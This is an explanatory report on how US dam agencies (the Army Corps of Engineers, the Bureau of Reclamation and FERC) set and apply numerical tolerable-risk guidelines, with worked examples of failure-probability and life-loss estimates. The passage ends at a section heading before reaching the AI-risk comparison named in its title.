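# Tolerable-Risk Guidelines in US Dam Safety, Compared with Cost-Benefit Tests and as a Model for Limiting Catastrophic AI Risk

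## What are tolerable-risk guidelines, and how did US dam agencies come to use them?

Tolerable-risk guidelines are numerical levels of risk that a dam's owner uses to judge whether the dam is safe enough. They help an agency whose dam might fail and drown people downstream decide whether to repair it, how far to go with the repair, and which of its other dams can wait. Two US federal agencies run their dam safety programs under such guidelines. The Army Corps of Engineers (the Corps) has dams for flood control, navigation, and other purposes, and the Bureau of Reclamation (Reclamation), part of the Department of the Interior, supplies water and hydroelectric power in the West. Neither agency requires a repair's benefits to exceed its cost, although cost determines how far they reduce risk once a dam has met the guidelines.

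The Corps is responsible for more than 700 dams (U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, *How Flood Mapping Tools Help USACE Decide to Invest*, 2025), and Reclamation manages 491 (Bureau of Reclamation, *Bureau Highlights*, 2026). Together they own 42% of federal dams (Congressional Research Service, *Dam Safety Overview and the Federal Role*). Reclamation's guidelines apply to 360 storage dams and dikes (Bureau of Reclamation, *Public Protection Guidelines*, 2022). These are in the "high" and "significant" hazard classes, which means a failure would probably kill people or do serious economic damage. The classes don't reflect how likely a failure is.

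### Basic terms

Engineers first identify a dam's potential failure modes, which are the specific chains of events that could end in an uncontrolled release of water from the reservoir. The annual failure probability is the estimated chance that the dam fails in a given year through any of these modes.

This chance is usually tiny for one dam but larger for an owner of hundreds. If each of the Bureau of Reclamation's 360 higher-hazard dams and dikes had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each year, and the failures were independent, the agency would have about a 3.5% chance of at least one failure in any given year and a roughly even chance of at least one within 20 years. Reclamation's *Guidelines for Achieving Public Protection in Dam Safety Decisionmaking* (2003) warned that a larger inventory and a longer exposure make it harder to be sure of avoiding a failure, and that a single failure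 would damage public trust.

Annualized life loss is the expected number of deaths per year. Agencies calculate it by multiplying the annual probability of each failure mode by the number of deaths it would cause, then adding the results. A dam with one chance in 10,000 of failing each year, and 50 deaths if it does, has an annualized life loss of 0.005, or one death every 200 years on average. A dam with one chance in 1,000 of failing each year, and five deaths if it does, has the same annualized life loss.

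Dam engineers also distinguish individual risk from societal risk. Individual risk is the yearly chance that the hazard kills the person most exposed to it, typically someone who lives just below the dam. It matters even where few people are exposed, because a single household also deserves protection. Societal risk is the risk of events that kill many people at once. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Governance and Guidelines* (2019), a chapter of a manual the agency shares with the Corps, compares highway deaths with a plane crash. More than 100 people may die in separate accidents on American highways on an ordinary day with little public notice, while one airliner crash with the same toll makes international news. Guidelines on societal risk reflect this greater aversion to many deaths at once by requiring a failure to be less likely the more people it would kill.

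Incremental risk is the risk from a dam's failure over and above the risk from flooding that would have occurred anyway. Suppose that during a great flood, water from the spillway would kill 10 people if the dam held, and 60 people would die if it failed. The incremental loss is 50 deaths. When an earthquake breaks a dam in dry weather, there is usually no other flood to subtract, so all the deaths count. The Corps also estimates and publicizes the risk from a dam that works as intended, which it calls non-breach risk. Reclamation's Dam Safety Office deals mainly with failure and leaves non-breach risk to another part of the agency.

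The main alternative to a risk guideline is a net-benefit test, under which an action is justified only if its expected benefits, in money, exceed its costs. To apply this test to safety, an analyst needs a monetary value for preventing a death. Economists use the value of a statistical life, which is the total amount people would pay for small reductions in risk that together would be expected to prevent one death. For example, if 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, the expected number of deaths would fall by one, and the value of a statistical life would be their combined payment of $10 million.

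A hypothetical dam shows how the two rules can lead to different decisions. It has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year, and a failure would kill 20 people. The annualized life loss is 0.02, so a repair that removed the risk entirely would save lives worth $200,000 a year. If the repair cost $50 million, the value of the lives saved would fall far short of the cost, and under a net-benefit test the case for repair would depend on property damage and the value of the stored water. Under the agencies' guidelines the case is already strong, because the failure probability is ten times the 1 in 10,000 that both agencies use as a basic threshold. *Safety of Dams* (2014), the regulation that governs the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' program, lets officials consider a project's other purposes only after the dam meets the guidelines, and bars them from speaking of trading public safety against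 those purposes.

### Design standards and their limits

Dam engineers traditionally checked a dam against established rules instead of estimating probabilities. The rules set which floods and earthquakes the dam had to survive, how strong its parts had to be, what margin of safety to leave, and which defensive features to include. A spillway, for example, might have to pass the "probable maximum flood", the largest that engineers think plausible at the site. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates dams that other parties own. Its *Risk-Informed Decision Making Guidelines* (2016) trace these rules to the big dam-owning agencies, which had worked them out for new dams. FERC says the approach has generally served safety well.

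But a dam could meet every rule about floods and still be in danger from other causes. FERC lists internal erosion, the reliability of spillway gates, and human and operational factors among the matters that design standards handle badly. Internal erosion happens when water seeping through a dam or its foundation carries soil away until a channel opens. Engineers can calculate the load from a flood, but erosion depends on flaws in the ground that nobody may have seen, and whether a gate opens during a storm depends on maintenance, power supply and the person on duty.

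Concentrating on the extreme case could even do harm. Reclamation pointed out in its 2003 guidelines that enlarging a spillway for the probable maximum flood may increase the danger to the public in smaller floods, which are much more common. The agency also observed that even the strictest standard leaves some chance of failure. According to FERC, many engineers had treated the remaining risk at a compliant dam as negligible without knowing what it was.

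For an owner of several hundred dams, the worst shortcoming of the standards was probably that they did not rank dams by urgency. A dam either meets a standard or falls short of it, so when dozens of old dams fall short, the owner still does not know which to fix first on a limited budget. The hazard classes of the late 1970s helped little, because a dam whose failure might kill two people went into the same "high" class as one whose failure might kill several thousand, and engineers treated both alike.

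Some people in the profession suspected that risk assessment was a way to justify cheaper repairs than the standards required. In 2003, the Australian National Committee on Large Dams (ANCOLD), an association of dam owners and engineers, replied that an assessment may show that a cheaper repair is enough, but could as easily show that a dam needs more protection than the standards require. Both the Corps and FERC have repeated this reply. ANCOLD is right that risk assessment does not inherently favor cheaper repairs, but whether an agency uses it to save money depends on where the agency sets its risk limits.

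The agencies all kept their standards. Reclamation uses risk estimates to choose what to do and standards to make sure it does the work properly. The Corps keeps a set of essential engineering guidelines within its risk program. FERC is the most cautious. It supports risk assessment as an addition to the standards, explaining that a limited number of people in the profession know how to do it, that estimating uncertainty requires better methods, and that the community has not yet widely accepted numerical criteria for risk to life.

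### How the guidelines developed

Teton Dam in Idaho, a large Reclamation storage dam, failed in 1976 while its reservoir was filling for the first time. Until then, Reclamation had examined its dams periodically and asked Congress for safety money one dam at a time. Teton and several other dam failures of the 1960s and 1970s led Congress to pass the Reclamation Safety of Dams Act of 1978. The act lets the Secretary of the Interior make whatever modifications the Secretary determines to be "reasonably required", but it sets no numerical standard for what that means. In 1979 a committee of federal agencies commissioned by the President issued the first Federal Guidelines for Dam Safety. The committee regarded risk-based analysis as a recent and unfinished tool and urged the agencies to research it, especially as it applied to floods, earthquakes and the chance of failure.

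The idea of tolerable risk came from British industrial regulation. In the 1960s the UK Atomic Energy Authority developed a curve that limited how often a reactor could release a given amount of radioactive iodine, with stricter limits for larger releases. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British regulator of workplace safety, later wrote about the tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations, and applied similar thinking to oil and gas after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988. In 2001 it published a framework for all hazardous industries. None of this work was specific to dams, but according to Reclamation's joint chapter with the Corps, the HSE framework provided the basis for much of the dam safety guidance now used around the world.

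Australian engineers applied this approach to dams. ANCOLD published a limit on societal risk for existing dams in 1994, and in 2003 it issued the risk assessment guidelines that American agencies later borrowed from. New South Wales's dam safety regulator adapted those guidelines for its own policy in 2006. The Canadian utility BC Hydro had adopted its own risk approach by 1995.

Reclamation was the first of the two US agencies to issue guidelines, with an interim version in 1997 and a final one in 2003. They used two measures, the annual failure probability and the annualized life loss. In 2003, Reclamation wrote that the industry had no commonly accepted standard for what risks are acceptable. It revised the guidelines in 2011 and again in December 2022. The 2022 revision keeps the basic values but simplifies the chart on which Reclamation plots a dam's risk, because overlapping lines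 had confused readers inside and outside the agency. It also adds a new explanation of the values for people with no training in decision science, and widens the use of ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), the test of how far to reduce a risk given the cost and difficulty of doing so.

Hurricane Katrina, which broke through the flood defenses of New Orleans in 2005, led the Corps to adopt similar guidelines. In 2006 the Corps began to treat the risk to life as a key input to all its dam and levee safety decisions. It also set up a Risk Management Center to run the assessments. Before that, by its own account, it had often recorded needs as they arose and fixed things as they broke. Its 2014 regulation names Reclamation's 2011 guidelines, ANCOLD's 2003 guidelines and the New South Wales policy as the models it adapted. The regulation is still in use, and the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers'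 *Spillway Inspection Instructions* (2026), a bulletin issued in February, supplements its inspection requirements. Graham (2026), the Chief of Engineers, told a House committee in April 2026 that the Corps sets priorities for dam safety work at its own dams "on a risk-informed basis".

When the 2014 regulation came out, the two agencies were already working on common guidance with FERC, the Tennessee Valley Authority and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). FEMA published it in 2015 as the Federal Guidelines for Dam Safety Risk Management. The guidelines give the agencies a shared vocabulary and procedure but don't bind them to a particular number, and each agency may depart from the guidelines where its mission requires.

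### What makes a risk tolerable

HSE draws its framework as an upside-down triangle with three bands. The top band is the unacceptable region, where only extraordinary circumstances can justify the risk. The middle band is the tolerable region, where people accept a risk to secure benefits. The bottom band is the broadly acceptable region, where the risk is insignificant and no one has to reduce it unless doing so is easy. The triangle's width at any height represents how much attention and money a risk of that size deserves.

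"Tolerable" therefore has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech. Under the Corps' definition, adapted from HSE, a tolerable risk meets four conditions: society is willing to live with it to secure certain benefits, society does not consider it negligible or ignore it, society is confident that the owner is managing it properly, and the owner keeps it under review and continues to reduce it where practicable.

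None of the four conditions includes a number, and two of them concern the owner's conduct. A dam with a very low estimated chance of failure would no longer meet the definition if its owner stopped inspecting it. The conditions also make toleration provisional, since a repair that is impracticable today may be easy in 20 years, and the owner would then have to reconsider. The numerical limits only mark the top of the tolerable region, and the Corps warns its staff not to use them alone to decide how safe a dam must be.

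The Corps makes one large change to the British scheme by holding that the broadly acceptable region does not apply to its dams. HSE reserves that region for risks about as small as those people treat as trivial in daily life, which usually come from activities that are not very dangerous in themselves or that an operator can easily control. The Corps reasons that a large reservoir above a town fits neither description. Because this argument rests on the nature of the hazard and not on an estimate of risk, it holds even for a dam whose calculated risk is minute. The diagram that accompanies the rule is a little softer and places Corps dams "generally" outside the region. In practice, the Corps must keep every dam under review, however low its risk. Once a dam's risk is below the limit, the Corps continues to reduce it until further measures are impracticable or not cost effective.

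Reclamation uses nearly the same numbers but declines to call them tolerable. Its 2022 guidelines apply only to its own dams and mission, and the agency expressly makes no claim about what risk society accepts, or ought to accept, in exchange for a dam's benefits. Under the guidelines, the justification for action grows stronger as risk rises above the thresholds and weaker as it falls below them. The Corps describes a risk above its limit as unacceptable except in extraordinary circumstances, which is a judgment made on society's behalf. Reclamation claims less, so its position is easier to defend, but it leaves more to the officials who decide about each dam. Both agencies treat the thresholds as guidelines rather than strict criteria because the risk estimates they compare with them are approximate.

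## How is the risk from one dam estimated?

A team of engineers estimates a dam's risk by working out how it could fail, how likely each kind of failure is, and how many people each would kill. Knight (2019), in *Dam Safety Risk Analysis and Risk Management Practice*, counted more than 1,300 such analyses done at Reclamation since the late 1990s. Most of the numbers in them come from engineers' judgment, because large dams seldom fail and no two are alike.

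### Describing how the dam could fail

The team first reads the records of the dam's design, construction and performance. It then lists potential failure modes in ordinary ("sunny day") operation, in floods and in earthquakes. The list can be long, so the team drops modes that are not credible, are extremely unlikely or would do little harm, and records its reasons.

For each remaining mode, the team writes a short account of the failure from start to finish. In an example from the Bureau of Reclamation, water seeps through fractured granite at one end of a dam. When the reservoir reaches a critical height, the water begins to scour soil from the base of the dam. No filter stops the soil from washing into cracks in the rock, and the clay above is stiff enough to hold the growing hole open. The hole reaches the downstream side, attempts to stop the leak fail, and the top of the dam collapses.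 Reclamation wants these accounts to name exact places, include only events that make matters worse, and avoid words like "could", so that the team can put a probability on each statement.

This work is useful even without the probabilities. Participants in the Association of State Dam Safety Officials/FEMA *Specialty Workshop on Risk Assessment for Dams* (2001) recommended it as standard practice for engineers who judge dams only by design standards. Knight thinks the most helpful result of a risk analysis is a better understanding of the dam's strengths and weaknesses.

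However, a failure mode must end in an uncontrolled release of the reservoir, which leaves out some serious events. Before 2017, a team at Oroville Dam in California had identified a possible failure of the concrete spillway chute, but set it aside because a broken chute would probably not release the reservoir. France, Baecher and colleagues (2020), in *Independent External Peer Review of the Risk Policies and Methodologies*, a review that Congress ordered after the chute broke in 2017, think this judgment may well have been correct. But with the chute broken, the owner could no longer control the reservoir level properly. Water flowed over the emergency spillway and eroded the ground below it, and nearly 190,000 people had to evacuate. The owner spent more than $1 billion on the response and repairs. Reclamation now analyzes incidents of this kind too, although it has no numerical guidelines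 for them.

### Multiplying along the chain

The team next breaks each account into a sequence of events, E₁ to Eₙ, and applies the multiplication rule of probability:

$$P(E_1E_2\dots E_n)=P(E_1)\times P(E_2\mid E_1)\times\dots\times P(E_n\mid E_1E_2\dots E_{n-1})$$

The first event is usually a load on the dam, such as a high reservoir level or an earthquake. The vertical bar means "given", so each later term is the probability of an event given that all the earlier ones have happened. The first term is a yearly probability, so the result is too.

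Consider an invented earth dam with two failure modes:

| Failure mode | Event | Probability, given the events before it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal erosion | The reservoir rises above a critical level during the year | 0.02 |
| | Seepage starts to carry soil away | 0.05 |
| | No filter or other material stops the soil | 0.3 |
| | The channel stays open and grows through the dam | 0.5 |
| | Nobody stops the erosion in time | 0.4 |
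| | The dam breaches | 0.5 |
| Earthquake | A severe earthquake strikes during the year | 0.0002 |
| | The soil under the dam loses its strength | 0.1 |
| | The top of the dam sinks below the water and the dam breaches | 0.5 |

The erosion probabilities multiply to 0.00003, or 3 in 100,000 per year. The earthquake probabilities multiply to 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000 per year.

Breaking the problem into steps lets people estimate very small probabilities without judging them directly. Few engineers have a feel for a chance of 3 in 100,000, but many can say whether a filter is more likely to work than not. However, errors in the same direction multiply too, although errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If the team set each of the last five erosion probabilities 50% too high, it would overstate the chance of failure by a factor of 7.6.

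Engineers draw the sequence as an event tree, a diagram that branches at each step according to what happens. For floods and earthquakes, the first branches represent different ranges of severity, since a moderate earthquake is more common than a severe one but less likely to break the dam. The engineers multiply the probabilities along each path, then add up the results for the paths that end in failure.

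### Where the probabilities come from

Flood and earthquake specialists estimate the loads in advance by published procedures. The team then judges how the dam would respond. According to the Bureau of Reclamation, estimators usually start from a neutral probability of 0.5, or from how often the event has happened at other dams, then list the evidence on each side and adjust the figure. At the invented dam, they might note that sandy material downstream of the core would probably trap escaping soil, but that the builders never tested it. They might settle on 0.3 for the chance that nothing stops the soil. A facilitator makes sure the estimators understand the question, challenges unreasonable answers, and may give outlying estimates less weight.

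Teams rely most on judgment for internal erosion. France and colleagues explain that engineers have no agreed physical model of how it develops, though they can calculate the stability of a slope or the strength of a gate. The reviewers prefer calculation where it is possible, because experience in many fields shows that it gives more accurate probabilities than asking experts directly.

One of the reviewers, Gregory Baecher, had earlier co-written *Risk and Uncertainty in Dam Safety* (2004) with Desmond Hartford, and the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers lists it among the references for its risk software. The France and colleagues review accepts that dam safety requires expert judgment, but calls the resulting numbers suspect unless the agencies obtain them through formal, tested procedures. It recommends three to five trained experts on each subject, who look for evidence against their first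 opinions. It prefers combining their answers mathematically to having them reach a consensus through discussion. The reviewers thought the manual that Reclamation and the Corps share covered only part of this.

In its 2022 guidelines, Reclamation replied to critics of expert judgment that its estimators judge simple physical events, which is easier than estimating the parameters of a statistical model. It also argued that an error by a factor of two or three should have little practical effect on decisions. The agency still lets the facilitator decide whether to exclude outlying estimates, which can remove careless answers but also the only correct one.

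Calculations have their own problems. Dutch engineers often suspect that the models they must use by law overstate the chance that some flood defenses will fail. *Expert judgment-based reliability analysis of the Dutch flood defense system* describes an attempt to improve estimates for dikes along the Rhine by combining expert opinions in a structured way. The experts estimated what river flows would cause at least one dike to fail, and the results ranged from 1 in 30 to 1 in 17,000 per year, which the researchers found plausible.

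An event tree contains only the sequences that somebody thought of. France and colleagues point out that many accidents result from unusual combinations of ordinary events, and that the agencies' guidelines did not discuss human error as a cause of failure. Taum Sauk Dam in Missouri, for example, failed because of an interaction between human actions, monitoring and control equipment, and the structure itself. Leaving out such sequences makes the risk estimate too low. Most methods for estimating human error come from the nuclear industry, and a workshop summary from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes risk analysis for dams as relatively new by comparison.

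### Estimating deaths

The Bureau of Reclamation estimates deaths mainly from the record of past floods. Its *Reclamation Consequence Estimating Methodology* (*RCEM*, 2015) draws on about 60 dam failures and natural floods. An analyst divides the land below the dam into stretches and estimates how many people would be in each, by time of day and season. The analyst then estimates how much warning they would get and how severe the flood would be, measured as depth multiplied by velocity. Charts of the past floods suggest a range of fatality rates for those conditions, and the analyst multiplies the rate by the number of people to estimate the deaths.

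The analyst counts everyone present before any evacuation, because the fatality rates from past floods already reflect the evacuations that took place. Warning time greatly affects the fatality rate. In Reclamation's previous method, the rate for people caught by a violent flood with no warning was more than 1,000 times the rate for people with hours of clear warning of a mild flood.

Suppose 200 people live just below the invented dam and 5,000 live in a town farther down the valley. Internal erosion would probably give some hours of warning. If the fatality rates were 15% near the dam and 0.2% in the town, the deaths would be 30 and 10, or 40 in total. An earthquake could break the dam with almost no warning. If the rates rose to 30% and 1.8%, the deaths would be 60 and 90, or 150 in total.

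Past floods are a poor guide to what would happen in a modern city. The Bureau of Reclamation acknowledges that none of its flood cases involved the rapid flooding of a very large city. France and colleagues add that about 80% of the cases are more than 30 years old, and that warning and evacuation have changed since then.

The Corps instead simulates the evacuation with a program called HEC-LifeSim, which follows individual people as they receive a warning, decide to leave and drive out on the available roads. With help from local officials, analysts enter estimates of how long it would take to notice the danger, tell the emergency managers, issue a warning, spread it and persuade people to act. If the water reaches a person, the chance of death depends on the water's depth and speed, and on whether the person is on foot, in a vehicle or in a building.

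The Corps compared the program's predicted death tolls with those of three real floods. According to France and colleagues, the predictions were consistent with the 68 deaths from a levee failure in New Orleans during Hurricane Katrina and the 39 deaths from the Kelly Barnes Dam failure of 1977. For the 2015 Joso levee failure in Japan, which killed two people, the program predicted about ten times the actual number of deaths, largely because it did not simulate rescues. Three floods are too few to establish how accurate the program is.

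A simulation also needs a forecast of how quickly the dam will break open, and specialists disagree about that. HR Wallingford, a British hydraulics research company, compared models of dam breaches and found that modelers differed significantly in the values they had to estimate.

The two methods give similarly wide ranges for the death toll from a dam failure. Corps staff told France and colleagues that the highest plausible toll is typically more than ten times the lowest, and often 100 times. Reclamation's staff usually allow for a toll ten times higher or lower than their estimate. The reviewers did not favor either method. Reclamation argues that a decision about repairs needs only the rough size of the death toll, while an emergency planner might need to know where traffic would jam.

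Analysts must also decide which deaths to attribute to the dam. If its flood would break other dams or levees downstream, FERC attributes the additional deaths to the dam that failed first.

### Combining the failure modes

For a dam with m failure modes, where mode i has an annual failure probability AFPᵢ and would kill Lᵢ people, the formula for annualized life loss is:

$$\text{Annualized life loss}=\sum_{i=1}^{m} L_i\times AFP_i$$

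For the invented dam, internal erosion contributes 40 × 0.00003 = 0.0012 expected deaths per year, and an earthquake contributes 150 × 0.00001 = 0.0015. The total is 0.0027, or one death every 370 years on average. An earthquake is a third as likely as internal erosion to destroy the dam, but it accounts for more than half of the expected deaths.

The total failure probability is 0.00003 + 0.00001, or 4 in 100,000 per year. Dividing the annualized life loss by this figure gives an average of 67.5 deaths per failure, but an actual failure of this dam would kill either about 40 people or about 150. The Bureau of Reclamation therefore does not use a single average death toll when it assesses a whole dam.

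Adding the probabilities is exact only if two failure modes can never happen together. Otherwise the sum counts their overlap twice. At the invented dam, the overlap is negligible. If the two modes were independent, both would occur in the same year about three times in ten billion years. But the error can be large when one event is likely to trigger several failures. Suppose an earthquake with a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 60% chance of breaking a spillway pier and a 70% chance of breaking a spillway wall, and either would release the reservoir. Adding gives 1.3 in 1,000, but the dam cannot fail from the earthquake more often than the earthquake happens. If the pier and wall fail independently once the shaking starts, the correct figure is 0.88 in 1,000.

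Reclamation and the Corps correct for this overlap, but France and colleagues call their procedure "approximate at best". The reviewers also found a related mistake in a 2012 analysis of Reclamation's Stampede Dam. The analysts had added the deaths expected with short, medium and long warnings, although only one of those could occur in any failure. The totals were close to correct, but only by luck. In that analysis, long warnings were likely and short ones unlikely. If those two probabilities had been swapped, the same mistake would have overstated the deaths about tenfold.

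### How reliable are the estimates?

Even one team's estimates can span a wide range. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Dam Safety Public Protection Guidelines* (2011) come with examples adapted from real analyses, including one of a 125-foot earth dam in an area of severe earthquakes. The team's best estimate was a yearly chance of 6 in 10,000 that shaking would lower the dam enough for water to flow over it, with a range from 0.6 to 15 in 10,000. For the failure of a spillway wall, the high estimate was 100 times the low one. These wide ranges mattered little for the decision, because the dam's risk would have been slightly above Reclamation's thresholds even if every low estimate had been correct.

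It is harder to say how far separate teams would differ on the same dam. *Computational Aspects of Dam Risk Analysis* describes a 2011 workshop where eight teams used various models to estimate the chance that one 80-meter concrete dam would slide on its foundation. *Comparison of methods used to determine the probability of failure* (Eddleston and Carter, 2006) applied Australian, American and British methods for internal erosion to six dams. Both exercises compared methods of calculation. Having several expert panels separately analyze every failure mode of one dam would better test the agencies' practice. FERC says a group of experts will rarely agree on all the details of an analysis but can usually agree on the key decisions.

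As another check, Tatalovich (1998), in *Comparison of Failure Modes From Risk Assessment and Historical Data*, compared early estimates by Reclamation's teams with historical failure rates for dams in the western United States. The figures below are failures per 100,000 years of a dam's operation.

| Cause of failure | Historical rate | Average of teams' estimates | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
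| Water overtopping the dam | 15.7 | 4.7 | 16 |
| Foundation | 1.9 | 134 | 17 |
| Internal erosion ("piping") | 9.5 | 3.2 | 20 |
| Sliding | 0.7 | 0.06 | 5 |
| Structural | 3.5 | 9.7 | 9 |
| Spillway | 0.9 | 6.8 | 12 |
| Earthquake | 0.7 | 18.5 | 42 |

The teams' average estimate was about 70 times the historical rate for foundation failures and 27 times the rate for failures caused by earthquakes, but a tenth of the rate for sliding failures. Tatalovich found that a few extreme estimates caused much of the discrepancy and the rest were fairly close to the record. The comparison doesn't prove that the teams were wrong, because they were studying particular dams, some with known defects, and a few decades of records provide little evidence about earthquakes that happen once in several thousand years.

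Reclamation's own record provides even less data. Tatalovich counted one failure in about 13,900 years of combined operation, or 7 per 100,000 years, and a second failure would have doubled that rate. France and colleagues suggest roughly 4 in 100,000 per year for internal erosion at modern, well-engineered dams. They don't expect every dam to match this figure, but they think an agency's estimates should average close to it and the agency should explain any difference. The invented dam's estimate of 3 in 100,000 would pass this check.

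Estimates can also change a lot when engineers study a dam more closely. The Corps reclassified Green Peter Dam in Oregon from high risk to low risk after years of study, according to the Columbia Basin Bulletin's *Corps Changes Classification Of Willamette Valley's Green Peter Dam*, although repairs to the spillway gates accounted for part of the improvement. More than 1.4 million people live and work downstream of Prado Dam in California. The Corps reclassified that dam from moderate to high urgency after a review found that its spillway might perform poorly in a large flood, as reported in Insurance Journal's *Army Corps of Engineers Raises Risk Assessment on Southern California Dam* (2019).

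Knight counted about 142 Reclamation dams that had gone through a more detailed study after a routine review, and about 60 that had reached the stage of planning how to reduce the risk. This suggests that closer study often weakened the case for repairs, although some of the studies may have been unfinished. Some fall in the risk estimates is to be expected, because the agency picks dams for further study partly because their estimates are high, and some of those estimates will be high by mistake. A dam with a mistakenly low estimate is less likely to be studied again before its next routine review, which comes every eight years.

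### Uncertainty and confidence

The Bureau of Reclamation distinguishes between uncertainty and confidence. Uncertainty is the range within which the best estimate could lie, because of chance or limited knowledge. Confidence is how unlikely new information is to change the estimate enough to matter when the agency compares it with its guidelines.

An agency can therefore be highly confident in a conclusion even when the range of plausible estimates is wide. The invented dam's annualized life loss of 0.0027 is above Reclamation's threshold of 0.001. If the plausible range ran from 0.0015 to 0.02, the uncertainty would be large, but the agency could be confident that the dam had a problem because the whole range would be above the threshold. If the range ran only from 0.0007 to 0.004, the uncertainty would be smaller, but the agency would be less confident because the true figure might be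 on either side of the threshold. France and colleagues would like the agencies to use "uncertainty" and "confidence" in their usual statistical senses.

Knight explains that when the estimated risk is high but confidence in the estimate is low, Reclamation usually collects more data and repeats the analysis. When both are high, it concentrates on reducing the risk, since more study would probably not change the decision.

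Judging how confident to be in a risk estimate takes as much skill as making the estimate. The Bureau of Reclamation's standard spreadsheet used to calculate the range for a whole dam by adding up the low estimates for each failure mode and, separately, the high estimates. Reclamation dropped this method in 2022, partly because the sums were statistically wrong and partly because some staff took the result as objective fact and hesitated to change it. The team estimating the risk now chooses the range itself.

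That choice matters most for dams near a threshold. Reclamation claims that an error of a factor of two or three should have little effect. This is reasonable for the earthquake-prone dam in its 2011 examples, which was far above the guidelines. But the invented dam's life loss is only 2.7 times the threshold, so a threefold error could put it on the wrong side of the threshold.

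## What limits do the agencies set, and where do the numbers come from?

The Corps, Reclamation and FERC all compare a dam's estimated risk with the same two numbers, an annual failure probability of 1 in 10,000 and an annualized life loss of 0.001. They differ on what happens when a dam exceeds them, and some of their reasons for the numbers are much better than others.

### The Corps' limits

In its 2014 regulation, which is still in force, the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers sets four limits for existing dams:

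| Measure | Limit |
|---|---|
| Annual failure probability, for all failure modes together | 1 in 10,000 |
| Individual risk, for the person or group most exposed | 1 in 10,000 per year |
| Annualized life loss | 0.001 |
| Societal risk | A line on an F-N chart, which allows a lower probability for a larger number of deaths |

The Corps calls a risk above any of these limits unacceptable except in extraordinary circumstances. The limits cover only incremental risk. Neither the Corps nor FERC sets a limit on deaths from flooding when a dam works as intended.

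The Corps bases the limits on equity, by which it means that everyone has a right to protection and that people should face roughly equal levels of risk. It concludes that owners should meet the limits whatever the cost, even if an economic analysis would not support the work. The agency therefore doesn't need a net-benefit test for its most dangerous dams. It considers efficiency, or getting the greatest benefit from limited resources, when deciding how far below the limits to go. But equity explains only why there should be a limit, not where to set it, and an agency could cite it equally well for a limit ten times higher or lower.

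The limit on individual risk adds little to the limit on failure probability. A person's risk of dying in a dam failure is never higher than the probability that the dam fails, and it is lower for the many people who might be away from home, receive a warning or survive the flood. A dam that meets the 1 in 10,000 limit on failure therefore also meets the 1 in 10,000 limit on individual risk.

The Corps is more lenient toward new dams than the Australian guidelines it adapted. ANCOLD and the New South Wales regulator limit individual risk from a new dam to 1 in 100,000 per year. The Corps uses 1 in 10,000 for both old and new dams, although it expects modern designs to pose less risk than that.

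### The Corps' four guidelines

In October 2022 the Corps placed its numerical limits within a broader test. The US Army Corps of Engineers' *Interim Approach for Risk-Informed Designs for Dam and Levee Projects* (2022) turned the four conditions in its definition of tolerable risk into four guidelines:

| Guideline | What the Corps must decide | Evidence it considers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Understanding the risk | Whether the benefits justify the risk | Limits on individual and societal risk, as well as economic and environmental harm |
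| 2. Building risk awareness | Whether the people responsible for the dam and the community below it know about the risk | Public meetings, news coverage, a current website |
| 3. Fulfilling daily responsibilities | Whether those responsible are monitoring and managing the risk | Inspections, instruments, maintenance, a tested emergency plan |
| 4. Actions to reduce risk | Whether any acceptable and cost-effective way to reduce the risk remains | The cost of each measure, how much it would reduce the risk, and progress so far |

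Only the first of the Corps's guidelines has numerical limits. Reclamation's 2022 guidelines describe the Corps's first two as counterparts of Reclamation's own numerical thresholds, but the Corps judges the second, risk awareness, entirely by qualitative evidence.

The numbers are also less decisive here than in the 2014 regulation. If a dam meets the societal limit but not the individual one, Corps staff check who is most exposed, whether those people would be likely to die, and whether they consider the dam's benefits worth the risk. The Corps may regard a risk as tolerable if it is making progress on reducing it, or if no further reduction is justifiable. It regards a risk as unacceptable if nobody is acting on it. A dam could therefore exceed a limit for years while the Corps studied and repaired it, and the Corps would not have to call the risk unacceptable. This is realistic for an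 owner with a long queue of repairs, but it means that "tolerable" partly describes the owner's efforts, while people downstream face the same danger in the meantime.

The 2022 bulletin also has no separate limit on failure probability, unlike the regulation. This matters for a dam that is fairly likely to fail but unlikely to kill anyone when it does.

The US Army Corps of Engineers has since replaced the bulletin with a revised version that has the same stated purpose. When the revised version expires, the Corps plans to incorporate its policy permanently into the dam safety regulation.

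### Reclamation's thresholds

The Bureau of Reclamation uses a single line with three segments, drawn on a chart of failure probability against the deaths a failure would cause. If a failure would kill 10 people or fewer, the threshold is a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per year. From 10 to 1,000 deaths, the threshold falls along a diagonal where annualized life loss is always 0.001. Above 1,000 deaths, it stays at 1 in 1,000,000, because Reclamation thinks that spending more on such unlikely failures brings diminishing returns. For a dam whose failure would kill L people, the threshold is:

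$$p(L)=\begin{cases}10^{-4} & L\le 10\\ 0.001/L & 10<L<1{,}000\\ 10^{-6} & L\ge 1{,}000\end{cases}$$

The formula gives these values:

| Deaths if the dam fails | Threshold for yearly failure probability | Annualized life loss at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 |

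The Bureau of Reclamation has no separate limit on individual risk. It uses failure probability instead, so its staff don't have to identify the most threatened people and calculate their individual risk. *Rationale Used to Develop Reclamation's Dam Safety Public Protection Guidelines* (2011), the agency's fullest account of its numbers, calls that a "potentially complex and unsettling task."

The 0.001 guideline became stricter in 2011, although the number stayed the same, because Reclamation began applying it to a dam's total risk. Until then, Reclamation had applied it separately to the risks from ordinary operation, floods and earthquakes, so a dam just below 0.001 in each category could have had a total of nearly 0.003.

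For major repairs, the agency aimed in 2011 to bring both measures down to a tenth of the guideline values. This margin leaves room for errors in the estimate and for "hazard creep", in which a dam's risk rises over the years. Reclamation reported that repairs typically met the target.

### Why Reclamation avoids "criteria" and "tolerable risk"

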